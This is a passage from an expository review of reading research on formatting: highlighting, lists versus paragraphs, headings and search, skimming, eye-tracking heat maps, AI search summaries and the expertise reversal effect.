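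More puzzlingly, marking improved transfer but had no effect on retention. We would expect the reverse from the isolation effect, which concerns memory for the marked items. The researchers suggest that the basic facts were easy enough to remember without help, while the marks helped students see which ideas belonged together in an explanation. Students who saw the marks did report needing less effort to find the important information. Alternatively, they may have remembered more of the marked facts and fewer of the others, which the single retention score couldn't show.

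Mason and colleagues tested a similar kind of marking and found no such gain in transfer. The two experiments differed in topic, test and delay, and it isn't clear which difference matters. For now, the claim that highlighting improves memory for the marked text is much better supported than any claim about its effect on understanding.

### Larger words, icons and half-bold words

Newer screen designs add emphasis automatically or in forms other than bold. In *Dynamik*, Nishida, Ishiguro and colleagues (2025) tested live subtitles that show nouns, verbs and other content words at 18 points and words such as "the" and "of" at 12. Eighty-four people, 18 of them native English speakers, watched six short news clips with these subtitles, ordinary ones, or subtitles that left out words such as "the" and "of".

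Among the 30 people with weaker English, the emphasis in the new subtitles increased how well they felt they understood the clip and reduced the effort they reported. But they didn't answer significantly more quiz questions correctly than they did with ordinary subtitles. Nishida and colleagues think the quiz may have tested memory more than comprehension, and one participant made the same complaint.

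The design also makes little use of isolation, because small grammatical words typically make up only about 40% of a text and the other 60% or so stay large. Grammar is a crude guide to which words matter, and some participants pointed out that the important words differ from person to person.

Hu, Stokes and colleagues (2026) studied small graphics placed inside paragraphs in *Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading*, tracking the eyes of just six people as they each read four passages. One passage, about roundabouts, had a coloured circle beside every mention of "roundabout", and another had tiny charts next to its numbers. The other two were plain.

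All six readers read the passage with circles more slowly than its plain counterpart, and on average they rated it more distracting. They answered 94% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 89% for the plain passage. For the passage with charts, they scored 78%, compared with 83% for its plain counterpart. Each passage had three questions, so the six readers gave 18 answers per passage, and each difference amounts to one answer. The slower reading was more consistent, but the passages covered different subjects, and the readers said they were less familiar with the one about roundabouts. The experiment suggests that decoration interrupts reading, but it is too small to establish this.

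"Bionic reading" puts the first letters of each word in bold. Its supporters claim that the bold letters give the eyes places to land, so that people read faster. Because it treats nearly every word alike, it can't make the important ones stand out. *Artificial fixation points using letter highlighting improves reading speed and comprehension* (Bhimani and Tas, 2026) reports gains on both measures from a similar technique. It is a conference poster that follows two earlier ones by the same group. Joshua Snell tested bionic reading itself in 2024 and found that it didn't make people read faster.

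## Are lists understood and remembered better than paragraphs?

People usually remember a set of items better from a vertical list than from a paragraph, but they may remember less of the text around the list. The experiments have mostly tested recall, so there is little evidence on whether lists help readers understand how the items fit together. Putting a whole document into bullets can make it slower to read and harder to use afterwards.

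### What changes when a paragraph becomes a list

The CDC's *Does the material use bulleted or numbered lists?*, a page of writing advice from the US public health agency, recommends lists of up to seven items because they make information easier to scan and read. Its example is a paragraph about type 2 diabetes, in which being overweight or obese is "one of the major risk factors" and having a close relative with diabetes "is also a risk factor". The revised version begins "You may be at risk for type 2 diabetes if you:" and puts each factor on its own line.

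The list makes it easy to see where each factor starts and how many there are. A reader can check one, decide it doesn't apply, and move on to the next. Someone who comes back later can find one factor without rereading the others.

However, the list leaves out the word "major", so being overweight now looks no more important than the other factors. The editor could have kept it by writing "Are overweight or obese (a major risk)", but it is easy to leave out because list items usually share one short grammatical form, with no natural place to say how they compare. Words such as "because" can be lost in the same way, as they were in the bulleted tablet instructions. The most useful experiments avoid this problem by keeping the wording almost identical and changing only the layout.

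### Recall of the items

In 2014, Jansen published five studies comparing bulleted lists with paragraphs in health flyers, direct-mail letters and recipes. Some people read the items in a list, and others read the same items in a paragraph. In three of the studies, people who read the list recalled more items. The gain was smaller when the items were dissimilar.

Similarity might matter because remembering some items in a list helps readers recall the others. For example, a flu leaflet might list "Wash your hands", "Cover your mouth" and "Stay at home", which are all ways to avoid spreading flu. A reader who remembers two of them knows what kind of thing the third must be. If the list were instead "Wash your hands", "Flu peaks in January" and "The clinic opens at nine", remembering one item would do little to help them recall the others. This explanation fits Jansen's result, but dissimilar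 items might also take more effort to read.

*Using Lists to Improve Text Access* reports two experiments by Seki on how readers use lists. In the first, 78 college students had one minute to read a Japanese passage that gave six purposes of learning or teaching a foreign language, such as communicating on business trips. After a two-minute maths quiz, they wrote down the purposes they remembered. For each purpose, Seki gave two points for recalling the main idea, or one point for recalling only a minor detail.

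| How the passage set out the six purposes | Average recall (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Vertical list with bullets | 6.6 |
| Vertical list with numbers | 7.1 |
| Paragraph with "first", "second" and so on | 5.8 |
| Paragraph with "to begin with", "next" and so on | 5.4 |

With only about 20 students per version, the differences among the four were not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). When Seki combined the two vertical lists and compared them with the two paragraphs, the lists averaged 6.8 and the paragraphs 5.6, a significant difference of about 0.57 standard deviations.

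Many students finished the passage with time to spare. Of the 39 who read a vertical list, 22 said they used that time to go back over the main points, compared with 13 of the 39 who read a paragraph. Across all versions, students who went back over the main points scored 7.0 on average, and students who read the passage only once scored 5.6. Seki concluded that easier rereading largely explained the better recall. That is plausible, but the students chose whether to reread, and the keener ones may have both reread more and remembered more.

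The second experiment recorded how another 20 students read either the bulleted version or the "to begin with" paragraph on a computer, with a limit of five minutes. They could see the layout of the whole page, but the words were dim until they clicked on a phrase. Both groups first read the text from beginning to end. When they reread it, students with the list jumped from point to point, while students with the paragraph mostly went through it in order again. The list readers took 181 seconds on average and the paragraph readers took 262, but the two groups recalled almost the same amount (9.5 and 9.6 out of 12).

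So the list improved recall when time was short and saved time when it wasn't. Seki describes the second result as faster understanding, but students only had to write down the purposes, which they could do without being able to explain any of them.

Selective rereading can't be the only reason lists help memory. In Lorch and Chen's experiment, the numbered sentences appeared on the screen one at a time and readers could not go back, yet the numbers still improved free recall. Seki reasonably treats this display method as a reason not to apply the result to ordinary pages, but the result also shows that marking items as a series can help someone who reads them only once.

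A list can also help people remember arguments. In an online experiment reported in *The impact of structural signals in advertisements promoting environmentally friendly behaviour* (2022), a Radboud University thesis, 123 participants read an advertisement with four arguments for deleting unwanted emails, set out as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a paragraph. People recalled more from either kind of list than from the paragraph, and bullets and numbers did equally well. But the lists were no more persuasive than the paragraph. The thesis suggests that persuasion may have depended more on people's existing knowledge and motivation.

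*The Role of Structural Signals in Environmental Advertisements*, another Radboud thesis, reports the same results from the same three formats and the same number of participants, 123. The two theses probably describe one experiment, so the second doesn't count as a replication. It adds the prediction that numbering would work better than bullets because it also shows how many arguments there are. With around 40 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a small advantage for numbering.

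### What readers forget

Seki scored recall of only the six purposes listed in the passage. Jansen also looked at the surrounding text, and in two of the five studies people remembered less of it when the items were in a bulleted list.

The list probably drew attention away from the rest of the page, much as key words in capitals did in the older experiment on printed text. Suppose a recipe lists eight ingredients and mentions in the paragraph above that the dough has to rest overnight. A cook who remembers the ingredients but forgets the resting time will start too late.

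Jansen doesn't seem to have found this loss in every study. When it does occur, asking people which version they liked might not reveal it, because people in two of Jansen's studies rated the text more favourably when it had a list. Arena voters also favour lists.

Langewitz, Ackermann and colleagues (2015), in *Improving patient recall of information*, found a related trade-off in speech. They showed psychology students a video of a doctor sending a patient home from the emergency department after chest pain, which was probably angina (pain caused by narrowed blood vessels in the heart). Both versions of the video included the same 28 items of information, which three doctors had agreed such a patient needs. In one version, the doctor grouped related items but didn't name the groups. In the other, he announced five topics at the start, such as "What is your diagnosis?", and named each again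 when he reached it.

The students weren't warned about a memory test, and had five minutes to write down what they remembered. Those who had heard the topics announced recalled 8.1 of the 28 items on average, while the others recalled 5.7, a difference of about 0.59 standard deviations. The students had no list to look at, so visible layout can't explain the gain. Making the structure explicit was enough to help, as in Mautone and Mayer's spoken lesson on flight. Langewitz and colleagues suggest that students formed chunks, which are groups of items remembered as one unit.

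Recall of individual items varied a lot, as this selection shows:

| Item | Recalled it, topics announced | Recalled it, topics not announced |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the nitroglycerin spray | 70% | 20% |
| The probable diagnosis is angina | 51% | 10% |
| Avoid physical stress | 51% | 15% |
| Return if chest pain spreads to the arms or jaw | 49% | 46% |
| Return at once if nitroglycerin doesn't stop the pain | 11% | 17% |
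| It is not a heart attack at the moment | 47% | 76% |
| Treatment has to start immediately | 5% | 22% |

The structured talk was much better at conveying the diagnosis and the names of the drugs. It made no reliable difference to how well students remembered the warning signs that should bring the patient back to hospital, which the researchers consider essential because knowing them could save a life. Students who heard the structured talk were significantly less likely to remember that the patient wasn't having a heart attack or that treatment had to start immediately.

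With 28 comparisons, one or two of these differences could be due to chance. The two versions also presented the information in different orders. The structured one ended with treatment, so students may have remembered the drugs partly because they had just heard about them. But the table shows why an average gain of 2.4 items is not enough to judge a format by: a patient could learn the name of the spray but not when to come back, which is more urgent.

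The students didn't notice any such problem. They rated the structured talk easier to understand (8.0 out of 10, compared with 6.1) and were more willing to recommend the doctor to friends. Langewitz and colleagues didn't test whether the students had understood more.

### When the whole document is in bullets

In the 1990s, staff at a BBC call centre in Glasgow answered the public's questions from briefing sheets, some of which were long bulleted lists. Campbell (1999), in *An investigation into the effect of formatting manipulations on reading*, tested that layout and found that it made information harder to find.

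Campbell took a 1,285-word text about skin disorders and gave every sentence its own bullet, without changing a word. Twelve students read either this version or ordinary paragraphs on a screen while a camera tracked their eyes. Those given paragraphs read 273 words a minute, while those given bullets read 188, almost a third fewer. The bullet readers' eyes also stopped more often on each page (189 times compared with 138) and for slightly longer each time. These are usual signs that a text is hard to read.

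If the slower readers had been studying the text more carefully, they should have known it better afterwards. Campbell tested this by asking students a question, showing them one page of the text, and timing how long they took to decide whether the answer was on it. When the answer was there, decision times did not differ significantly between the two versions. When it wasn't, students who had read paragraphs took about 3.1 seconds and students who had read bullets took about 5.7, roughly as long as people in a later experiment who had never read the document.

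Students searched some pages in the layout they had read and others in the other layout. They searched faster when the layout was familiar, but neither layout was inherently faster to search. An experiment with 24 other students, done on paper, found the same pattern, with faster searches after reading paragraphs. The disadvantage of bullets therefore seems to have arisen during reading, when students were learning what the text contained and where.

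Campbell then kept the first sentence of each paragraph as ordinary text and turned only the sentences after it into bullets. This time, 24 students read six documents on subjects such as adoption, asthma and tinnitus. On screen, they read the new layout as fast as paragraphs (238 and 234 words a minute). It also made the later search faster, at 3.4 seconds on average compared with 4.2. When students had to search a document they hadn't read, the layout made no difference.

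The opening sentence may help by telling readers what the bullets have in common. Campbell suggests that without it, readers may treat each bullet as a separate paragraph and have trouble connecting it to the others. That would explain the slow reading, but it remains a hypothesis about comprehension because none of these experiments asked students to explain the text.

The evidence on reading speed is also limited. Only six students read the fully bulleted text on screen, and the text was a single document. In a final experiment, Campbell compared paragraphs, full bulleting and bullets under an opening sentence, and found no difference in reading speed. Those readers knew they would have to show where information had appeared by pointing to a blurred copy of the page, and they read much more slowly than the earlier readers. Full bulleting may therefore slow people down only when they are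 reading normally.

Even so, Campbell's results help explain the more favourable ones. Seki's bullets came after a question about the purpose of language learning and a sentence introducing the answers, and ordinary text followed them. The CDC's list completes an opening phrase. In both cases, readers know what the items are examples of before they reach them. An AI answer made up almost entirely of bullets is closer to Campbell's first version, and evidence for a short list inside a paragraph doesn't apply to it.

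### What belongs in a list

The best-tested use of a list is to present parallel items that each make sense alone, such as Seki's six purposes or the four arguments for deleting emails. A reader can follow the third argument without understanding the second.

Instructions for medicines also contain many separate facts, such as the dose, the time of day and whether to take the tablet with food. Morrow, Leirer and Altieri concluded in 1995 that list formats improve medication instructions for older adults. In 1998, Morrow and colleagues studied how lists and category headings affect age differences in understanding such instructions. Wogalter and Shaver (2001) compared search times for lists and paragraphs of symptoms to watch for in a product manual. Symptoms are separate facts too, since a reader with a headache only needs to know whether headaches are among them.

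There is less evidence that lists suit steps in a procedure, though it is reasonable to expect that they do. Jansen's study of recipes and Morrow's study of medication instructions come close to testing this, while Seki tested only parallel items and recommended further research on step-by-step lists in software manuals. Numbering may matter more for steps than it did in the Radboud experiment, where the arguments could have come in any order. Someone following a recipe needs to know which step comes next, and a number also helps them find their place again after looking away.

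None of these experiments isolated what happens when the items depend on one another. Consider a short invented argument:

> Rents rose because the city built few homes. It built few homes because the railway owned most of the empty land. Buying that land would therefore do more to lower rents than a grant for builders.

A summary in bullets could easily look like this:

> - Rents rose
> - The city built few homes
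> - The railway owned most of the empty land
> - Buying the land is better than a grant for builders

All four bullets are accurate, and a reader might recall them better than the paragraph. But the list leaves out why buying the land would work better than a grant, which was the point of the argument. Its readers would probably be worse at judging whether the plan would still make sense in a city where builders already owned plenty of land. Here too, the loss would come more from the missing words than from the bullets.

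Lists can contain reasons. One of Seki's bullets explained that learning a language helps people understand a foreign culture because they experience the culture along with the language. The claim and its reason were in the same bullet, so a reader who returned to one would find the other. Lists that put a reason in a different bullet from the thing it explains have not been tested.

Readers of a list could miss a qualification even when its wording is intact. In one of Campbell's sample texts, a bullet about the skin condition psoriasis says that many people improve in sunlight and that some doctors recommend artificial sunlight. The next bullet warns that artificial sunlight is only for severe cases, because ultraviolet rays may cause skin cancer. Someone reading about the treatment in a paragraph is likely to continue into the warning. With a list, the selective rereading that saved Seki's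 students time could lead them to go back to the first bullet, find what they wanted and stop before the warning.

To test this directly, experimenters could print the same sentences about psoriasis as a paragraph, as two bullets, and as one bullet with the warning included, and ask readers whether someone with a mild case should try artificial sunlight. Campbell asked students to locate facts, so the results don't show whether readers would connect the treatment with its warning.

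## Does formatting help people who skim or search?

Headings that name their topics help readers find a fact in a long text much faster, and plain paragraph breaks help too. There is less evidence about skimming, because experiments have mostly studied how skimmers divide their time and seldom compared layouts. Few of these studies tested understanding.

### Three ways to use a page

If a guide for tenants has sections headed "Deposits", "Repairs" and "Moving out", someone searching for the notice period can go to "Moving out", find the number and ignore the rest.

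Someone skimming wants the guide's main advice. These headings list its subjects but not its advice, so they only help this reader choose where to look. A heading such as "Ask for your deposit back in writing" would give the advice itself.

Someone reading to learn may want to know whether they can move out early because the landlord won't fix the heating. Like the reader with flu in the tablet example, they would have to connect facts under two headings, here "Repairs" and "Moving out", so skipping to one of them wouldn't be enough.

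People also adjust how they read to suit the task. In two experiments by Wilkinson, Reader and Payne, learners spent more time on easier online texts when time was short, and shifted towards harder ones when their learning goals were more demanding. A layout that suits someone in a hurry may therefore not suit the same person when they have more time or a more demanding goal.

### Searching for a fact

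In *Effects of headings and familiarity with a text on strategies for searching* (2000), Klusewitz and Lorch videotaped college students as they searched chapter-length texts for answers to specific questions. Headings that named the topics shortened the search. Showing how the topics fitted into a hierarchy made no detectable difference. Marking where sections began without naming their topics didn't help either, and it slowed students who already knew the text.

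Cauchard, Eyrolle and colleagues (2010), in *Visual Signals Vertically Extend the Perceptual Span in Searching a Text*, separated these effects more clearly. They gave 88 university students texts of about 2,700 words, spread over seven screens, and had them click on the sentences that answered questions such as how many parrot species are endangered. Some students' texts had topic headings such as "Parrots". Others had the same headings with every letter replaced by an X, paragraph breaks without headings, or no breaks at all.

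Each student searched one text normally and another through a moving window that showed only about five lines around where they were looking.

| Version of the text | Average search time, whole screen visible | Average search time, five lines visible |
|---|---|---|
| Topic headings | 31 seconds | 59 seconds |
| Headings made of Xs | 74 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Paragraph breaks only | 85 seconds | 104 seconds |
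| No breaks | 184 seconds | 165 seconds |

When the whole screen was visible, paragraph breaks alone cut search time by 99 seconds. But few writers would publish 2,700 words without a break, so it is fairer to compare headings with ordinary paragraphs. Adding headings to those paragraphs cut the search from 85 seconds to 31. Most of this gain came from the words in the headings, since the search took 74 seconds when rows of Xs replaced them.

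Headings save time because people can see that a heading is there before their eyes are close enough to read it. They jump straight to it, read it, and jump to the next if it's the wrong one. When the window hid distant headings, the jumps became shorter and the search took almost twice as long. In the text with no breaks, people had nothing to jump to, so hiding most of the screen did not slow them down.

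Paragraph breaks helped here but not in Klusewitz and Lorch's experiment. Cauchard and colleagues think this is because their texts had only one or two section boundaries per page, while the earlier texts often had three. A reader who checks the start of each section has to stop more often when there are more sections. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, a heading above every two or three sentences could be less useful than a few well-spaced ones.

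The task suited headings very well because each question contained words from the right heading, but a tenant who wonders "Can they keep my money?" has to guess that the answer is under "Deposits". The texts were also much longer than many chatbot answers, and headings save less searching when the whole answer fits on one screen.

Students also searched faster as they became familiar with a text. Their first search took 140 seconds on average and their third took 59, so even people who are only looking for facts learn something about where things are.

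### The Nebraska website

Web designers often rely on a different experiment. Morkes and Nielsen (1997), in *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective*, tested five versions of a tourism website about Nebraska on 51 people, about ten per version. The control version was written in promotional language. The concise version had about half as many words. The scannable version kept the control's text but added headings, bullets and bold keywords. A fourth version used neutral language, and a fifth combined all three changes.

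Participants searched for facts, took a memory test, drew a map of the site's structure and rated their satisfaction.

| Version | Task time (seconds) | Wrong answers per person | Memory score (of 1) | Time to draw site map (seconds) | Satisfaction (of 10) | Gain in "usability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 359 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 185 | 5.7 | |
| Concise | 209 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 130 | 7.1 | 58% |
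| Scannable | 229 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 198 | 7.4 | 47% |
| Neutral | 280 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 159 | 6.9 | 27% |
| Combined | 149 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 130 | 7.0 | 124% |

The usability score is a geometric mean. For each measure, the researchers compared a version with the control, so that a ratio above 1 meant an improvement. They then multiplied the five ratios and took the fifth root. For the scannable version, this gives

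$$\left(\frac{359}{229} \times \frac{0.82}{0.30} \times \frac{0.55}{0.41} \times \frac{185}{198} \times \frac{7.4}{5.7}\right)^{1/5} \approx 1.47$$

or a gain of 47%. This doesn't mean that people understood 47% more. The score mixes speed, accuracy, memory and opinion, and none of its five parts tests whether people could explain or apply what they had read.

It also depends heavily on a few wrong answers. The largest ratio in the calculation is the one for wrong answers, and without it the scannable version's gain falls to about 26%. The combined version is even more sensitive, because its users gave only one wrong answer in total, and a second would have cut the gain from 124% to about 95%.

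Only the scannable version comes close to isolating the effect of layout. Its users finished the tasks 36% faster than the control group, made fewer mistakes and remembered more. But they took slightly longer to draw the site's structure, the task we would most expect headings to help. Users of the concise version, which didn't have the added formatting, were even faster and had a higher memory score. With about ten people per version, the difference between the scannable and concise versions isn't reliable, but the experiment supports cutting words at least as strongly as adding bullets.

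The 124% can't be credited to layout alone, because the combined version was also shorter and less boastful, and it left out facts. SIUE's *Writing for the Web*, a university guide, reproduces sample passages from the site. The neutral version gives the number of visitors to each of six attractions, such as 86,598 for Carhenge, while the combined version lists only the names. Readers who want to know which places are popular will get through the shorter list sooner, but they can't learn from it how popular each place is.

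Morkes and Nielsen then rewrote pages from the website of Sun, a computer company, in the same way. In *Applying Writing Guidelines to Web Pages*, they report an overall gain of 159%. The error score improved by 809%, compared with 80% for task time, 100% for memory and 37% for satisfaction. Without the error score, the overall gain would be about 70%. The rewriting again changed wording, length and layout together.

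In a separate study of 19 people, 79% always scanned a new page and only 16% read it word by word. In *How Users Read on the Web*, Nielsen (1997) concluded that web pages need highlighted keywords, meaningful subheadings and bulleted lists. This is sensible advice for helping people find things, but counting how many people scan doesn't measure how much they learn from scanning. Nielsen published this work on his own website, while the experiments on headings and search appeared in peer-reviewed journals.

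### What skimmers keep and lose

In *Text Skimming*, Duggan and Payne (2009) tested whether skimming works. They gave students two texts, one about hypnosis and one about attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, each just over 3,000 words long and divided into 11 pages with headings. The students had a little over five minutes per text, so reading all of it would have required about 600 words a minute. Each student skimmed one text freely and was given only half of the other, to read at a normal pace.

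Afterwards, the 32 students in each experiment judged whether statements were true or false according to the whole text. Some statements were about its main ideas, some were about details, and others required an inference. The researchers scored the students with *d*′, which is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as people get better at telling true statements from false ones. This is different from the *d* used for effect sizes.

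| What the comparison group could read | Main ideas: skimming / half | Details: skimming / half | Inferences: skimming / half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First or second half of the text | 1.67 / 1.13 | 0.92 / 0.86 | 1.38 / 1.21 |
| First half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.27 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 1.36 / 1.32 |
| Second half of every paragraph | 1.42 / 1.21 | 0.85 / 0.61 | 1.36 / 1.31 |
| Half of the topics, on a site with few links | 1.19 / 1.22 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 1.06 / 1.19 |
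| Half of the topics, on a site with more links | 1.44 / 1.05 | 0.65 / 0.89 | 1.09 / 0.96 |

Skimming gave a reliable advantage only for main ideas, and only in the first and last rows. It gave none for details or inferences in any experiment. So someone who has five minutes for a long report and needs only the main points would do better to skim all of it than to read the first half.

Skimming is still worse than having time to read everything. Duggan and Payne describe four experiments by Masson from 1982 in which faster reading reduced memory for important statements, unimportant statements and inferences by roughly equal amounts. They didn't compare skimming with full reading themselves.

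The results for half-paragraphs suggest that skimmers gain mostly by spreading their reading across the whole text. People who saw an arbitrary half of every paragraph, with the rest replaced by Xs, did about as well as people who chose what to read. But choosing may also help. In *Skim reading by satisficing* (2011), Duggan and Payne reanalysed the eye movements from this experiment and found that readers could direct their attention to the most important information, which improved their memory for the text's meaning. Because both papers use the same recordings, the second is not an independent confirmation.

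Those recordings also show that skimmers looked longer at the first half of each paragraph than the second, at paragraphs near the top of the page, and at early pages. Duggan and Payne explain this as satisficing, or settling for what is good enough. A skimmer reads a paragraph until it stops providing enough new information, then jumps to the next one.

If that is right, what a writer puts first matters a lot to skimmers. Even in a paragraph, they could stop before a warning such as the one about artificial sunlight for psoriasis. Putting the warning in bold might catch their eye, but the researchers didn't test bold type or bullets, and they used the same page headings in every version.

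The researchers did vary how easily students could move around the site. When the site had few links, students had to go back up through a menu to reach another topic, and skimming lost its advantage. The advantage returned when links let them move within a topic and on to the next. Layout can therefore help skimmers by making it easy to leave one section for another.

In the first experiment, skimming also made students more likely to call any statement true. They wrongly accepted 40% of the false statements about details after skimming, compared with 32% after reading half of the text. This may be because someone who has glanced at every topic finds a false statement familiar enough to accept.

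### Scanning patterns and heat maps

Much of what designers say about scanning comes from eye-tracking reports by Nielsen's consultancy. In 2006, Nielsen described an F-shaped pattern, in which people look across the top of a page a few times and then down its left side. The firm has since described several others. In a layer-cake pattern, people look from heading to heading and skip most of the text between them. In a spotted pattern, they look for particular words or shapes, such as links or numbers. In a committed pattern, they read nearly everything, usually because they care about the subject.

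These descriptions are useful, but they don't show which layouts help people learn more. A layer-cake pattern could mean that headings led a reader quickly to the right section, or that the reader read the headings and missed a qualification underneath. The F pattern isn't universal. Duggan and Payne didn't see it in their skimmers, though they caution that people may scan differently on the web, where pages vary more.

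The F-shape became famous through heat maps, which colour the parts of a page where people looked most. A heat map combines many people's eye movements and doesn't show their order, so someone who checks all the headings and then returns to read one section can produce the same colours as someone who goes straight down the page. If the map fades towards the bottom, everyone may have read the lower paragraphs less carefully, or half of the people may have left while the rest read on as before. This matters to a designer because shortening the lower paragraphs might help in the first case but not in the second.

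Stark Adam, Quinn and Edmonds (2007) reported on an eye-tracking project for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation. They acknowledged that eye tracking can't measure comprehension, so they tested it separately. People had up to five minutes with one of three presentations of the same information about bird flu, then answered nine factual questions. Of the 156 people who got at least seven right, 46% had seen a version with no continuous story, only a map, questions and answers, a chart of numbers and similar pieces. Another 28% had seen a story with a map and a fact box, and 26% had seen a conventional story with a photograph.

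If similar numbers of people saw each version, this is a substantial advantage for breaking up a story made of facts. But the editors rewrote and repackaged the material, so layout wasn't the only difference, and readers didn't have to explain how a bird flu epidemic might develop. Stark Adam herself warned against presenting every story this way.

### Search pages with AI summaries

Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their links. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 36 people as they used ten imitation Google pages with these summaries. Each person read a short scenario, such as wanting to know how much the average American gives to charity, and looked at the results for as long as they liked.

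On average, people looked at the summary for 27 seconds and the ten links for 15, although the links took up 2.7 times as much space. They also looked at the summary longer per word, spending 170 milliseconds compared with 100 on the first link and about 50 or less on most of the others.

The combined heat map still showed the most looking at the top left, where the summary now appeared. The first link received 9% of looking time, compared with 31% in an earlier study of pages with links only and 20% when a short direct answer appeared above the links. Allawati and colleagues note that the studies used different people and designs, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much attention the summary took.

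We can't tell how much of that attention was due to formatting. The summary was always at the top and came from AI, and the researchers didn't compare a bulleted summary with the same words in a paragraph. One participant praised the summaries for listing the information in points, but most of those who trusted them mentioned convenience more generally.

People may have spent longer on the summary because it interested them, because it was hard to follow, or because they started at the top. How they divided their time between the summary and the links also varied somewhat with the task. When the scenario called for a simple fact, they spent an average of 33 seconds on the summary and 14 on the links. When they had to interpret information, the averages were 26 and 19 seconds, and the difference was no longer reliable.

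Each person decided when they had seen enough, and the researchers didn't test what anyone had learned. Of the 33 people who gave written opinions, 15 found the summaries more useful than the links and 12 preferred the links. Fifteen trusted the links more, and 12 trusted the summaries more. Several said they checked the summary against the links.

Allawati and colleagues found no earlier laboratory eye-tracking research on how people use generative search tools. Their results may not apply to a chatbot's own page, where a long answer can fill several screens and may have no list of links beside it.

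## Which readers gain most from visible structure?

Readers who are new to a subject usually gain most from headings, outlines and other visible structure. Readers who know the subject gain less, and in some experiments they learned more without the help. The evidence that they gain less is stronger than the evidence that structure harms their learning, and much of it comes from lessons and diagrams rather than ordinary text.

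### Why support can stop helping

Expertise reversal is the finding that support which helps novices can stop helping people who know the subject, or even hinder them. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, traces it to working memory, which can handle only a few new pieces of information at a time. Novices lack the organised knowledge they need to decide what to attend to, so without guidance they have to search, which uses up attention they need for learning. Experts have that knowledge, and reconciling it with added guidance also takes attention.

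A first-time buyer reading a guide to mortgages may not know what to compare, and can learn it from headings such as "Interest rates", "Fees" and "Early repayment". A mortgage broker already knows what to compare and may organise the subject differently, starting with the borrower's income. Fitting the headings to that scheme could be a small distraction.

Experts may also be older than novices, or more interested in the subject. To rule out these explanations, Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller followed the same trainees as they learned to read electrical wiring diagrams. At first, the trainees learned far more from diagrams with embedded explanations than from diagrams alone (*d* = 1.89 on a test of finding faults). After intensive training, they did better with the diagram alone (*d* = −0.88, where the minus sign means the explanations made scores worse).

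*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports another experiment, in which 93 students learned statistical data analysis. To give some of them more expertise, a randomly chosen group first got an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations. Explanations in the main lesson then had different effects on the two groups. This reversal appeared on the transfer test but not on the retention test.

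The most recent meta-analysis, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025), covers 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers. People with low prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support (*d* = 0.505), while those with high prior knowledge learned less (*d* = −0.428). The effect was strongest in higher education and smaller in languages and the humanities.

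Those two figures shouldn't be read as the effects of headings, because research on expertise reversal covers many kinds of support, including worked examples, which show every step of a solution. Kalyuga expects support to interfere most when experts can't avoid processing it, as when they have to study a worked example. A broker can glance at the heading "Fees" and move on, so headings probably do experts less harm than the average suggests. The pattern also isn't universal, since a meta-analysis of lessons divided into short segments found the opposite for retention.

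### Headings and outlines

The most direct evidence on headings comes from *Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, where headings improved free recall of unfamiliar topics but not of familiar ones. A reader who knows a topic well can probably recall it without a heading as a cue. The same reader could therefore benefit from headings in some parts of a text but not others, depending on which topics they already know.

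In summaries, by contrast, headings and familiarity each affected which topics people included, but the effect of headings did not depend on familiarity. Headings had more influence when the text discussed a topic only briefly. Lorch and Lorch suggest that readers use both headings and the amount of discussion to work out a text's topic structure. A page on oil spills shows readers that the topic matters, but they could easily pass over two sentences on acid rain if there were no heading. Even readers who know a subject may therefore rely on headings to judge what the author considers important.

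Kalyuga's review includes several experiments on other ways of showing or arranging a text's structure. A positive number in this table means that people did better with the first version named:

| Versions compared | Measure | *d*, less knowledgeable | *d*, more knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic outline or list of key terms, shown during a recorded lecture | Recall of central ideas | 0.29 | −1.05 |
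| The same | Recall of details | 0.19 | −0.53 |
| Hierarchical map of topics or network map, in linked pages | Recall of content | 0.84 | −0.73 |
| Hierarchy of linked pages or one continuous text | Comprehension | 1.66 | −0.17 |
| Interactive overviews or none, in linked pages | Learning | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| Definitions above unfamiliar words or in a glossary | Comprehension | 0.30 | −0.53 |

The less knowledgeable group gained more from the first version in every row. The results with minus signs are less reliable. The comparison of linked pages with continuous text had only ten people in each group, and Kalyuga notes that neither its result for knowledgeable readers nor the one for topic maps was statistically significant.

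The outline result is the most striking, because an outline is close to a set of headings. In Lambiotte and Dansereau's experiment, students who knew little biology recalled slightly more with an outline of the lecture, while students who knew more did much better with only a list of terms. Perhaps the list left the more knowledgeable students free to organise the material their own way. The result may not apply to someone reading a page with headings, because the students were tested on their recall of a lecture, which they couldn't reread.

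The last row is a closer test of layout, because the definitions were the same and only their position changed. Fifth-graders understood more when each definition appeared directly above the word, while university students understood more when the definitions were in a glossary at the end. Reading times suggested that the university students were spending effort on definitions they didn't need, which are harder to skip between the lines than in a glossary.

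### Should writers leave gaps for readers to fill?

A text can also help readers by stating how its ideas are connected. An invented passage about the heart might say, "The valve does not close fully. The heart has to work harder." A fuller version would be, "Because the valve does not close fully, some blood leaks back, so the heart has to pump it again and works harder." A reader who knows how valves work can supply the step missing from the first version, but one who doesn't may remember both facts without seeing how they are related.

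McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, asked whether knowledgeable readers might benefit more from filling gaps in a text themselves. In the first experiment, junior high school students read one of three versions of a biology text, and did better with versions that made the overall organisation clear and explained more. In the second, students read one of four versions of a text, which varied separately in how explicitly they connected neighbouring sentences and how clearly they related their parts to the overall topic.

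Students who knew little about the subject benefited from the more coherent text. Knowledgeable students did better with the least coherent version on measures of the situation model, which were inference questions, problem solving, and sorting key words from the text. They did not do better with that version in free recall or on questions about what the text stated. Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) notes that the coherent text improved recall for everyone.

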